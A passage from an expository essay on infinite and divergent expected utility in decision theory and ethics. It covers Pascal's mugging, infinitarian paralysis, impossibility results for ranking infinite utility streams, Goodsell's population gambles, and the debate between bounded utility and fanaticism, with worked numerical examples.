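Whether the rewards cancel also depends on how one arranges them. If Pascal's utility is computable and has no upper limit, de Blanc's method produces infinitely many hypotheses on which paying is better and infinitely many on which refusing is better, in each case by more than the hypothesis's low probability can offset. The difference in expected utility between the two options is then a sum with infinitely many positive terms and infinitely many negative terms of size at least 1. Pairing the terms symmetrically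 can give zero, but the sum doesn't converge absolutely, so arranging them differently can make either option come out better.

Symmetry is also harder to defend when the mugger relies on ordinary evidence instead of magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger appeals to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. An action that slightly lowers the risk of extinction has no obvious counterpart that raises it by the same amount. Hiller and Hasan accept that their reply works only where such a counterpart exists, though they think one exists for at least some of the risks Balfour discusses.

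## Value summed over infinitely many people

Most of the divergent totals so far are sums over possible outcomes. A total can also diverge within a single outcome, when we add up value over infinitely many people. Limiting each person's welfare doesn't prevent this. If infinitely many people each have a welfare of 1, the total is infinite, and it is still infinite if one person's welfare rises to 2.

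### Infinitarian paralysis

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) calls a world "canonically infinite" if, for some fixed positive number ε, infinitely many of its parts have a value of ε or more and infinitely many have a value of −ε or less. The parts could be lives, experiences or whole societies. The good and the bad both have infinite sums, as the gains and losses do in the Pasadena gamble, so the total is undefined. Our acts add or remove only a finite amount, which changes neither sum. A theory that ranks acts by total value therefore can't rank ending world hunger above causing a famine. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis".

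Any positive probability that the world is canonically infinite is enough to cause paralysis, because it makes the expected amounts of good and bad both infinite whatever one does. That probability isn't tiny. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that inflation, an influential though disputed theory in cosmology, implies infinitely many near-copies of every local event.

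Bostrom thinks this problem is more serious than Pascal's Wager or the St. Petersburg gamble. Someone who declines Pascal's Wager can say that she doesn't value heaven infinitely. But on the theory that a world's value is the sum of the values of its parts, infinitely many equally happy lives have infinite value, and no one can deny this without giving up the theory.

### Discounting as normalizing

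Unequal weights can make the total finite. Suppose every generation has a welfare between 0 and 1, and each generation's weight is 0.99 times the previous generation's. The weights 1, 0.99, 0.9801 and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so total weighted welfare is at most 100. Helping any generation still raises the total.

Dividing the weights by 100 gives a probability distribution over generations, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.0099 and so on. The discounted total is 100 times the expected welfare of a generation drawn from this distribution. Any non-negative weights with a finite, positive total can be normalized in the same way. Such weights can't all be equal, because there is no uniform probability distribution over the integers.

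The inequality is also large. In any set of weights that totals 100, at most 10,000 generations can have a weight of 0.01 or more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 69 generations have just over half of the total weight, and a gain for the present generation counts as much as a gain about 23,000 times larger for people a thousand generations later. The mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible".

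Discounting fails if welfare grows too quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99 per generation, if each generation is 2% better off than the last, each term of the sum is 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098 times the one before, and the total is infinite. Welfare has to be integrable under the distribution over generations, just as utility has to be integrable under a gamble.

Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, proposes that neither the present nor the future alone should determine the ranking. Discounting lets the present alone determine it. If welfare is bounded and one future has a higher discounted total than another, no change after some sufficiently distant generation can reverse their order. Chichilnisky proves that some rankings satisfy both requirements. One such ranking adds a discounted total to a term that depends only on the level at which welfare finally settles. This gives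 weight to the distant future as a whole, but each early generation still counts for more than each late one.

### Why no formula treats everyone equally

Economists call an infinite list of welfare levels, one for each person or generation, a utility stream. Discounting gives each stream a number by taking a weighted sum. Another formula might give each stream a number and still treat everyone equally, but Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that this is impossible under two axioms:

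- Strong Pareto: if someone is better off in one stream than in another and nobody is worse off, the first stream gets a higher number.
- Finite anonymity: if two people swap welfare levels, the number stays the same.

No function from streams to real numbers satisfies both axioms, even if every welfare level is 0 or 1. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends the result using the same basic construction.

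Let each person have a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every fraction belongs to someone. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let S(r) be the stream in which people with fractions below r have welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. Let S⁺(r) be the same stream, except that it also gives welfare 1 to a sequence of people whose fractions approach r from above. By Pareto, S⁺(r) has a higher number than S(r), so there is a gap between the two numbers.

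For any s larger than r, only finitely many of the extra people in S⁺(r) have fractions of s or more. If they swap welfare levels with people who have 0 in S⁺(r) and fractions below s, everyone is at least as well off in S(s) as in the resulting stream, and infinitely many people are better off. S(s) therefore has a higher number than S⁺(r), so the gaps for r and s don't overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so each real number between 0 and 1 would have its own fraction. This is impossible because one can list all the fractions in a sequence but not all the real numbers.

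Crespo and colleagues show that the result holds even if a ranking only has to count improvements that help infinitely many people. So a ranking of all streams that treats people equally and counts these improvements has no real-valued utility function to exponentiate or rescale.

Caring about equality instead of equal treatment leads to a similar problem, which Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2007) study in *Continuity and Egalitarianism in the Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*. Suppose people have welfare levels of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which total 2 and are better than everyone having 0. Dividing the first thousand people's welfare equally among them gives each about 0.002, and everyone after them has even less. An egalitarian shouldn't think this makes things worse. But if enough people are included, everyone ends up as close to 0 as we like. A continuous ranking, in which tiny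 changes for everyone can't reverse a strict preference, must then rank the equalized distribution below the original, which contradicts the egalitarian view.

### Complete rankings that no one can construct

One could give up numbers and ask only for a complete ranking, meaning one that compares every pair of streams. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying Pareto and finite anonymity exist. But the proof uses the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain selections exist without describing how to make them. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that no such ranking can be described explicitly.

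Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, confirmed this with an argument about random streams. In its simplest version, a fair coin sets each person's welfare to 0 or 1. Suppose two streams are produced this way, and the probability that the first is better than the second is well defined. Reordering finitely many people in either stream doesn't affect which is better, so a theorem of probability theory implies that this probability is 0 or 1. It can't be 1, because by symmetry the second stream would then also be better than the first with probability 1. So the two streams are equally good with probability 1, and some stream z must be exactly as good as almost all the others.

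Reversing the first person's welfare in every stream makes each stream strictly better or strictly worse, by Pareto, so the streams that were as good as z no longer are. But reversing one fair coin leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the streams as good as z and a group of streams not as good as z would both have probability 1. This is a contradiction, so the ranking must be non-measurable, meaning that the probability that one stream beats another is sometimes undefined.

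Zame infers that no one can prove such a ranking exists from the axioms of set theory used in nearly all of economics, which include only a weak form of the axiom of choice. The full axiom of choice guarantees that one exists, but even then no one can take an explicitly defined ranking and prove that it meets both requirements. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2009) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route.

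Zame also stated that any equal-treatment ranking must leave almost all pairs of streams tied or incomparable. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) disprove this in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* by showing that some complete rankings of this kind have almost no ties. Zame's other theorems are unaffected, so the difficulty is in describing the ranking, not in a lack of strict preferences.

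An example from Lauwers makes clear what information is missing. For each n, compare the totals of the first n generations, and prefer the stream that is ahead for a "large" set of values of n. Take the streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The first is ahead whenever n is odd, and the totals are equal whenever n is even. To decide whether the first stream is better, we have to say whether the odd numbers or the even numbers are the large set. A complete ranking needs a consistent answer for every set of integers and its complement, and no one can write down a rule that provides this. (Some proposals for infinite totals that behave like ordinary numbers use the same device.)

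### Rankings that leave some streams unranked

Most practical proposals accept that some pairs of streams can't be compared. One compares streams person by person and adds up the differences. Another, the overtaking criterion, ranks a stream higher if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays there. A third compares average welfare over the first n generations as n grows. The table shows how each ranks three pairs of streams, with discounting for comparison.

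| Rule | 2, 1, 1, 1, … or 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 3, 2, 3, 2, … or 4, 0, 4, 0, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … or 0, 1, 0, 1, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 0.99 | First | First | First |
| Sum of differences | First | No verdict | No verdict |
| Overtaking | First | First | No verdict |
| Long-run average | Equal | First | Equal |

Tarsney and Wilkinson defend the sum of differences on the grounds that almost every proposal for extending totals to infinite worlds implies it. They require the sum to be the same whatever order people are counted in, so the rule needs no special ordering. If an act affects only finitely many people, we can ignore everyone else, and saving a life makes the world better, which avoids Bostrom's paralysis in these cases. The rule cannot rank the outcomes when infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose by similar amounts. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider it improbable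 but possible that our acts have infinite effects of a predictable kind, and they regard those cases as unsolved.

Long-run averages can compare many of these cases, but the welfare of any finite group doesn't affect them. Raising the welfare of a million people by 1 each adds 1,000,000/n to the average of the first n, which approaches zero as n grows. Some infinite groups don't affect the average either, such as generations 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, because they make up a shrinking share of the first n generations as n grows.

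The best defence of averages is that equality requires them in an infinite population. Crespo and colleagues argue that if no generation matters more than any other, each one is negligible compared with the whole, just as a single trader is negligible in economic models of very large markets. This defence is reasonable for choosing between policies that affect a fixed share of all generations. But it means accepting the paralysis for acts with finite effects, because feeding a starving city and starving a well-fed one both leave the average unchanged.

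Averages also depend on the order of counting. If infinitely many people have welfare 1 and infinitely many have welfare 0, alternating between them gives an average of 1/2, while listing two people with welfare 1 for each person with welfare 0 gives 2/3. Overtaking has the same weakness. In the table's middle column, the first stream gains 2 in every even generation and loses 1 in every odd one, so it moves ahead. If we instead count three odd generations for each even one, it falls behind by another 1 with every four generations counted.

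Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, whose work Bostrom discusses, reply that the order isn't arbitrary if we add up value over times or places instead of people, because times and places have an "essential natural order" and people don't. We can therefore compare outcomes by the total value in a region around us as the region grows. This is the best defence of using growing regions. Unlike averages, the totals reflect every saved life, because a life stays in the region once the region has grown to include it.

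But value then depends on where people are. Suppose infinitely many people have welfare 1 and infinitely many have −1, and they live along an endless line of planets with two happy people for each unhappy one. The total welfare in a region rises without limit as the region grows. Now suppose everyone gains 0.1, but the same people move so that there are two unhappy people for each happy one. Each group of three now totals 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.7, so the regional total falls without limit. The rule ranks the second world lower even though every person is better off in it. A defender of the rule has to say that where and when people live can outweigh a benefit to everyone.

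Even with a fixed order in time, running totals can favour the present. Lauwers gives the streams 1, 0, 0, … and 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which have the same total. Overtaking ranks the first higher because the second stream's running total never reaches 1. The sum of differences ranks them equally. A more decisive variant of overtaking also ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because its running total is never lower and often higher. But if the count starts one generation later, the ranking reverses.

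### Finite populations without a limit

Infinite populations aren't necessary for trouble. In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, Goodsell (2020) considers gambles in which the population is always finite but could be of any size. Two principles seem plausible for such gambles:

- Anteriority: two gambles are equally good if each possible person has the same chance of existing in both and, given that she exists, the same chance of reaching each level of welfare.
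- Dominance: if one gamble is at least as likely as another to give an outcome at least as good as any given outcome, it is at least as good. If it is also more likely to do so for some outcome, it is better.

Anteriority expresses the idea that only people's welfare matters, so two gambles that offer every possible person the same chances should be equally good. Dominance expresses the idea that a gamble's value depends only on how good and how likely its outcomes are.

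Goodsell shows that they conflict with a version of the St. Petersburg gamble. A fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads, on toss n. In gamble A, 2ⁿ people come into existence on Jupiter, all with the same good life. In gamble C, a second fair coin decides whether the 2ⁿ people live on Jupiter or on Saturn. The value of an outcome doesn't depend on which people have these lives, so A and C are equally good by Dominance.

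In gamble D, the second coin decides between creating nobody and creating 2ⁿ people on both planets. Each possible person has the same chance of existing in D as in C. For example, the first person on Jupiter has a chance of one half in both. By Anteriority, C and D are therefore equally good. But the number of people created has a different distribution:

| People created | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
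| Probability in A and C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Probability in D | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The probabilities for all larger numbers also match. The only difference is that A and C have a half chance of two extra people where D has a half chance of none. If extra people with good lives make the world better, Dominance implies that A and C are better than D. (If one thinks extra people never improve the world, the argument works equally well with terrible lives.)

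The conflict arises because the expected number of people is infinite. Suppose the game creates nobody if the first ten tosses are all tails. D then has a 1 in 2,048 chance of creating 2,048 people, which A and C lack. This chance adds one expected person, as does the 1 in 2 chance of creating two people in A and C. As the limit on tosses rises, D's extra chance becomes smaller and the population it would create becomes larger. In the unlimited game, the extra chance disappears.

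Goodsell concludes that Anteriority is false, which has the strange consequence that we need to know what has been done on Saturn before deciding what to do on Jupiter. Suppose Saturn's representative has arranged for 2ⁿ people to exist there if the second coin lands heads. We can arrange for 2ⁿ people to exist on Jupiter if the same coin lands heads, which gives D, or if it lands tails, which gives C. C is better, even though our choice changes no possible person's chances and has no effect on Saturn.

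The proof doesn't assume that value is unbounded. Someone who ranks gambles by the expected value of a bounded function of total welfare can keep Dominance but still has to reject Anteriority.

Goodsell also considers restricting Anteriority to gambles with finitely many possible people. A further example applies this version to two people, Ann and Bob, whose welfare is set by the payoffs of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's tickets. In the first gamble, each gets what the St. Petersburg ticket Z pays. In the second, Ann gets what X pays and Bob gets what Y pays. Each person's chances are the same in both gambles, so the restricted principle implies that the gambles are equally good. But the second always gives Ann and Bob 2 more in total, so if value is total welfare, it is better by Dominance.

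This example works only if each person's welfare is unbounded. In a postscript to the dissertation version, Goodsell proves that the restricted principle is consistent if each person's welfare is bounded. The principle is also consistent when welfare is unbounded, if it covers only gambles in which each person's expected welfare exists. Goodsell adds that if infinite populations are also possible, infinitely many happy people should be better than any finite number, so outcomes could no longer all have real-valued utilities.

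## Bounding the utility function

If utility has an upper and a lower limit, every gamble has a finite expected utility, whatever a person believes. Savage's axioms and Russell and Isaacs's principle about infinite mixtures both support such limits. Most objections come from ethics, where bounding utility leads to strange choices about very large numbers of lives.

### Bounded value and bounded utility

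*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of limit. Bounded value means that outcomes themselves can only be so good. For example, someone might think that a happy life of ten billion years is almost as good as a life could be, so further years add almost nothing. Bounded utility leaves goodness unlimited but applies a function that levels off to it before averaging. Twice as many happy lives can then be twice as good, even though the utility that enters the average hardly rises. This amounts to extreme risk aversion.

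The distinction between bounded utility and bounded value needs a measure of value that doesn't come from preferences over gambles, such as a count of happy lives. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses Broome's suggestion that "twice as good" may mean only what it implies for choices between gambles. On that view, bounded utility and bounded value are the same thing.

Ordinary risk aversion doesn't bound the utility function, since logarithmic utility is risk-averse but unbounded. The philosopher Lara Buchak represents risk aversion differently, by replacing a probability p with a weight r(p). A gamble that gives outcome y with probability p and nothing otherwise is then worth r(p)u(y), which still grows without limit if u does.

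Beckstead and Thomas doubt that value is bounded even for the years of a single life, and find the idea less plausible for other goods. They are most sceptical about a lower bound, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

### A bounded function in numbers

Let v be the value of an outcome, measured in happy days and never negative, and let

u(v) = 1 − exp(−v/k)

Utility starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. The constant k determines how quickly utility rises with v. Utility is 0.63 when v equals k and 0.99995 when v is 10k. When v is much smaller than k, utility is close to v/k, so the person behaves almost as if she were maximizing the expected number of happy days.

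Suppose x happy days have utility 1 − e^(−x/k), with k = 1,000, and the St. Petersburg gamble gives 2ⁿ happy days with probability 1/2ⁿ for each positive integer n. The gamble's expected utility is about 0.0101, the same as 10.1 happy days for certain. Larger prizes can't make the expected utility infinite, because utility stays below 1 and each prize therefore adds at most its own probability.

Now suppose a mugger asks her for something worth one happy day. Keeping it has utility 1 − exp(−1/k), or about 1/k. If he keeps his promise with probability p and she otherwise gets nothing, handing it over has an expected utility below p, however much he promises. She therefore refuses every offer when p is below about 1/k.

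| k, in happy days | Sure amount as good as the St. Petersburg gamble | Chance below which she refuses every mugger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 20.0 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 billion | 30.0 | 1 in 1 billion |

Bostrom's Pascal thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger is honest. If k is 10¹², Pascal keeps his wallet whatever the mugger offers. He would still give up something, as Kosonen points out about bounded theories in general, but at most a ten-thousandth of a happy day, or about nine seconds. If k is 10¹⁸, the promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth about 63 times as much as the wallet, so Pascal hands the wallet over.

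### What a bound repairs

The St. Petersburg gamble now has a value-weighted distribution. With k = 1,000, the first toss accounts for 9.9% of the expected utility, the tenth for 6.2% and the twentieth for less than 0.01%. The function u can also be read as a cumulative distribution, because it gives the chance that v meets a target drawn from an exponential distribution with mean k.

Exponential weights also normalize whenever there is a reference distribution. When utility was n, the number of happy days, and the reference probabilities were proportional to 1/n³, Z was infinite for every positive α. With the bounded function, Z always lies between 1 and exp(α).

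The formula has no lower bound when v is negative, so it needs a change if outcomes can be bad. At v = −10k, it gives about −22,000. One solution is to give each loss the same utility as an equal gain, with the sign reversed. All utilities then lie between −1 and 1, and even the Pasadena gamble has an expected utility.

Bounding the utility function does not make Z finite when infinitely many outcomes have equal prior weight, because each outcome still adds at least exp(−α) to Z. A bound also doesn't help compare infinite populations by their total welfare. If infinitely many people each have a welfare of 1 in one world and 2 in another, both totals are infinite, so both worlds have utility 1. If the good and the bad in a world are both infinite, its total welfare is undefined, so the utility function cannot be applied to it.

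### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas describe someone on her deathbed who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

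Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three properties:

- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness: for any finite payoff and any positive probability, however small, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the first payoff for certain.
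- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" decrease in probability, there is some payoff and some slight decrease in its probability for which no finite increase in the payoff can compensate.
- Non-transitivity: some gamble A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a ranking isn't timid, a large enough payoff always compensates for a slight fall in probability. A finite number of these trades can reduce the probability from certainty to any positive level. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than the original sure thing, so the ranking is fanatical.

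With the bounded function and k = 1,000 years, the dying woman makes four trades, which give her a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years and an expected utility of 0.99596. She refuses the next ticket because it works with probability 0.99501, so its expected utility can't exceed 0.99501 however many years the devil offers. Raising k only delays her refusal. If k is 10¹⁰⁰ years, she stops after 101 trades, with a 90% chance of surviving.

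Her refusal may seem sensible, since 10,000 years is a great deal to lose. Beckstead and Thomas therefore use an example in which the loss is unlikely. Suppose a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. A modified mechanism saves 10,000 if the ticket wins, but it fails 1% of the time and then saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. If the ticket wins, each version almost certainly saves ten times as many people as the one before, and at worst saves one fewer. After 1,000 changes, a failure saves nobody, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A timid ranking must place some version below the one before it. With k = 100 lives, the first change counts as an improvement but the second does not, even though the second adds a 9.9% chance of saving 90,000 more people and only a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer.

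The same pattern can appear with a fair coin. One gamble gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If k is 100 million years, the extra years add about 10⁻⁴⁴ to utility and the extra second subtracts about 10⁻¹⁶, so the first gamble has higher expected utility. A lower bound has the opposite effect. In Kosonen's example, the chance of one more lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of vastly more unhappy lives.

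### Lives in ancient Egypt

Critics of average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by people's average welfare, have long objected that it makes the value of having a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) raises a similar objection to rejecting fanaticism.

Under the mirrored function with k = 1,000, the choice between a sure gain of 100 and a 12% chance of gaining 1,000 depends on the total value of the rest of history. If that total is zero, the sure gain adds 0.095 to expected utility and the risky one adds 0.076. If the ancient world contained so much misery that the total is −1,000, the sure gain adds only 0.039, while the risky one still adds 0.076. Discoveries about ancient Egypt could therefore reverse the choice, even though neither option affects Egypt. Only linear and exponential functions avoid this dependence for every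 fixed background, and each is unbounded in at least one direction.

Uncertainty about distant events can matter even if value is never negative. In a case from Beckstead and Thomas, a remote galaxy contains n happy lives with probability p and is otherwise empty. We can either create n lives here with a tiny probability q, only if the galaxy is empty, or create N lives whenever the galaxy contains the n lives, which has probability p. Let N be a trillion times n, and p a trillion times q. Creating N lives seems obviously better. But if n is 30k, the much smaller chance of creating far fewer lives has higher expected utility under the bounded function, because the N lives are added only when utility is already almost at its limit.

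These objections rest on separability, the general principle that adding the same unaffected gamble to two options shouldn't change which is better. Combined with stochastic dominance and transitivity, it implies fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) answers that these premises can't all be true, using a result that Goodsell had applied to populations. As with Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's tickets, an extra coin toss links two gambles. Each is slightly worse than a St. Petersburg gamble whose prizes are happy lives, so by separability two copies of that gamble should be better than the linked pair. But the pair always creates exactly as many lives as the two copies.

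Russell also describes a bounded theory that keeps separability. It applies one bounded function to nearby value and another to distant value, then adds the results. What happened in Egypt then can't affect our choices, but moving people between regions can change the value of the world. If each region uses 1 − exp(−v/k), a total value of 2k has utility 0.86 when it is all in one region and 1.26 when it is split equally between the two.

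In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts Russell's objection and weakens separability to cover only background gambles that are independent of the choice. This avoids Russell's contradiction, which depends on linked gambles. The argument for fanaticism survives because broad uncertainty about the past can favour long shots. Suppose the options are a sure 1 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000. Let the value of the past follow a Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail on each side, with a scale of 1,000. With the past added to both options, the long shot is more likely to exceed every level of total value. For example, its chance of exceeding 5,000 is 0.44%, against 0.34% for the sure gain. The long shot is therefore better by stochastic dominance when the past is included, and weakened separability implies that it is still better when the past is left out.

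Wilkinson defends the weaker principle by imagining that we learn how the past turned out. Whatever we learn, the choice is between the same two gambles, shifted by a constant. This supports the principle only if such shifts don't matter, which someone with bounded utility already denies. So the new argument removes a contradiction but gives her no further reason to drop the bound. It does show how much she has to deny, since the background can be independent of everything she does.

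Wilkinson's Indology argument, as Russell presents it, targets people who agree that a known past is irrelevant but still reject fanaticism. Such a person may prefer the long shot while she is uncertain about the ancient Indus Valley, even though she knows that years of research would reverse that preference whatever they revealed. It seems absurd that she should need to do the research before changing her mind. Russell replies that the principle behind this complaint also counts against fanaticism. The principle is that if one option is no better than another given each possible answer to a question, it is no better before we know the answer. Fanatics violate this with St. Petersburg gambles, as Lin did with her two tickets. Someone who maximizes bounded expected utility doesn't violate it. For her, the right choice can depend on what the research reveals, so she faces the Egyptology objection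 but not the Indology one.

### Better for no one

Kosonen shows that bounded utility, combined with the view that a population's value is its total welfare, violates Ex Ante Pareto. Under this principle, one gamble is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

Suppose a fair coin determines how well a large group of people fare, and only Alice's welfare depends on our choice. Let k be 100.

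| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility of total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Alice 10, others 200 | Alice 10, others 0 | 0.486 |
| Risky | Alice 25, others 200 | Alice 0, others 0 | 0.447 |

The risky option is better for Alice if she maximizes her expected welfare. It is also better for her if she is as cautious as the bounded function, which, applied to her welfare alone, gives 0.111 for the risky option and 0.095 for the safe one. Everyone else is indifferent between the two. Yet the bounded theory recommends the safe option, because the risky one would benefit Alice when the others are already well off and harm her when they are not.

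The problem would remain even if Alice had a different attitude to risk. If an even chance of gaining or losing some fixed amount of welfare were acceptable at every level of total welfare, each further step of that size would add at least as much utility as the one before, and utility would have no upper bound. If refusing this gamble were acceptable at every level, utility would have no lower bound. A function with both bounds must therefore sometimes favour the gamble and sometimes oppose it, depending on other people's welfare. Alice's own interest in the gamble doesn't change with their welfare, so the function must sometimes conflict with her interest.

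Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* uses a similar idea to argue for fanaticism about rescues. A boat can go either to a small island with 10 people, which it is certain to reach, or to a large island with 20,000 people, which it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching. If nobody knows who is on which island, heading for the small island gives each person a 0.05% chance of rescue, and heading for the large one gives each person a 0.1% chance. It seems better to double everyone's chance. It shouldn't matter who is saved, so the large island also seems better when we know who is on which island. But a utility function with k = 1,000 lives ranks heading for the small island higher.

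Goodsell showed that a closely related principle about individual chances conflicts with dominance, whether or not value is bounded, so a defender of bounded utility could reply that nobody can fully respect individual chances. But Goodsell's conflict requires gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and Alice and the islanders face gambles with at most two.

### Small changes in large probabilities

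Many people want to bound utility because fanaticism seems absurd. Robert Aumann argued in 1977 that if utility is unbounded, there is some prize so good that a person would prefer a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of winning it, with death otherwise, to a long and happy life. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real decisions rarely look like this. Someone who works to prevent human extinction typically changes an already substantial probability by a tiny amount, rather than creating a tiny probability where there was none.

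In such cases, bounded utility can favour long shots more than expected value does. Suppose humanity has a 999,999 in a million chance of a future worth 20k, and otherwise faces extinction, worth 0. We can either add a benefit of k/100 whatever happens or slightly reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who maximizes expected value prefers the benefit unless the risk falls by more than 1 in 2,000, which is impossible because the total risk is only 1 in a million. With the bounded function, a reduction of 1 in 100 million is enough to make reducing the risk the better choice. The benefit is almost worthless in the good future, because utility there is already close to 1.

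To see whether another theory could do better, Tarsney considers the requirement that some sure improvement should always outweigh a small enough shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the outcomes are. The table shows why this fails. For brevity, it treats one third as a small probability. The three states are equally likely, and the numbers count happy days.

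| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step adds one day in every state and then removes four days in one state. Under the requirement, every step is an improvement, but the final result is one day worse in every state. The same construction works with a thousand states or a trillion. The requirement therefore conflicts with three modest assumptions: preferences don't form cycles, a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one, and for any outcome, there is a better one.

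Someone could satisfy the requirement almost completely by making utility constant beyond a threshold, such as a trillion long and happy lives. Improvements beyond the threshold would then add no utility, even when they are certain. Tarsney finds this implausible and suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences, so that one may rationally either accept or refuse long shots.

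This weakens one of the main reasons for adopting a bound. Bounded utility rejects Aumann's gamble but can still let tiny shifts in probability decide the choices people actually face. That doesn't make bounded utility inconsistent, since it never meets the requirement in full.

### Choosing the bound

Raising k gives more weight to large numbers of lives but also makes the agent more vulnerable to muggers. Bostrom estimates that a future civilization could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives. For utility to be roughly proportional to the number of lives on that scale, k has to be well above 10⁵². Someone with such a k would let one person die for a 1 in 10⁵¹ chance of saving enough others. If k is only a trillion, she refuses that offer, but she values a future with 10⁵² lives hardly more than one with 10¹⁴.

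The mathematics gives no reason to choose any particular value between these. Weitzman had the same problem with the floor on consumption, where the answer was finite but depended on a number that nobody could measure. The value of the St. Petersburg gamble is less sensitive to this choice, since multiplying k by a thousand adds only about ten days to it.

Doubt about whether utility should be bounded causes a further problem. Suppose someone is almost sure that utility is bounded but gives some credence to an unbounded theory. Beckstead and Thomas assume that she treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximizes expected utility. They also assume that she prefers one gamble to another if every theory she takes seriously ranks it at least as high and one ranks it higher. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her own utility function is a weighted sum of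 the theories' functions. If any of those is unbounded, so is the sum, and she becomes a fanatic. She could avoid this by following the theory she finds most probable and ignoring all the others.

### What fanatics have to accept

Defenders of a bound can say that timidity appears only near the limit. With k at a trillion lives, a 1% chance of saving 10,001 people is still better than saving 100 for certain, just as expected value implies. This answer works well when the bound applies to what a single choice can affect. If it applies to the total value of the world, that total may already be near the limit when we make ordinary choices. The results are then odd when the past is uncertain. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, historians in a utopia can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history, and it can be better to benefit a few people only if the conspiracy is real than to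 benefit everyone only if it isn't.

Their stronger reply is that fanaticism violates principles too. Beckstead and Thomas show that it produces St. Petersburg gambles without assuming expected utility theory. Given any payoff, fanaticism implies that there is a second payoff so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, then a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers each of the new payoffs at its stated probability is better than every payoff it could give. But a gamble that is better than every possible result of another gamble should be better than that gamble, so this one should be better than itself, which is impossible.

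Fanatics must also prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on searching for infinite value instead of building a utopia, and they may never become certain enough to stop. If they use the bounded function instead, an infinite payoff has a utility of 1, so they will not sacrifice even one unit of value for it when its chance is below about 1/k.

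Wilkinson doubts that our intuitions about such cases are very reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. People who ignore differences of that size may misjudge long shots too. This is a fair reply to the objection that fanaticism feels wrong, but it doesn't answer the argument from dominance, which doesn't rely on intuitions about small probabilities.

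The dominance violations arise only in gambles with infinitely many outcomes, whereas the cases of the dying woman, the raffle and the islanders involve only a few outcomes. Someone who could be sure of never facing an infinite gamble would therefore have good reason to reject the bound. But De Blanc's theorem implies that this is hard to guarantee, because someone with unbounded utility and a standard simplicity prior already faces such a gamble whenever she considers an action she hasn't tried.

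## Tempering utilities and ignoring small probabilities

Bounding changes the utility function, while other repairs leave it unchanged and weaken its influence on choice. These include averaging utilities differently, penalizing departures from a reference distribution, choosing by the rank of utilities instead of their size, and ignoring outcomes that are too unlikely.

### Exponential averages

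An exponential average applies the risk-sensitive controller's formula for costs to utilities:

V = (1/β) ln E[exp(βu)]

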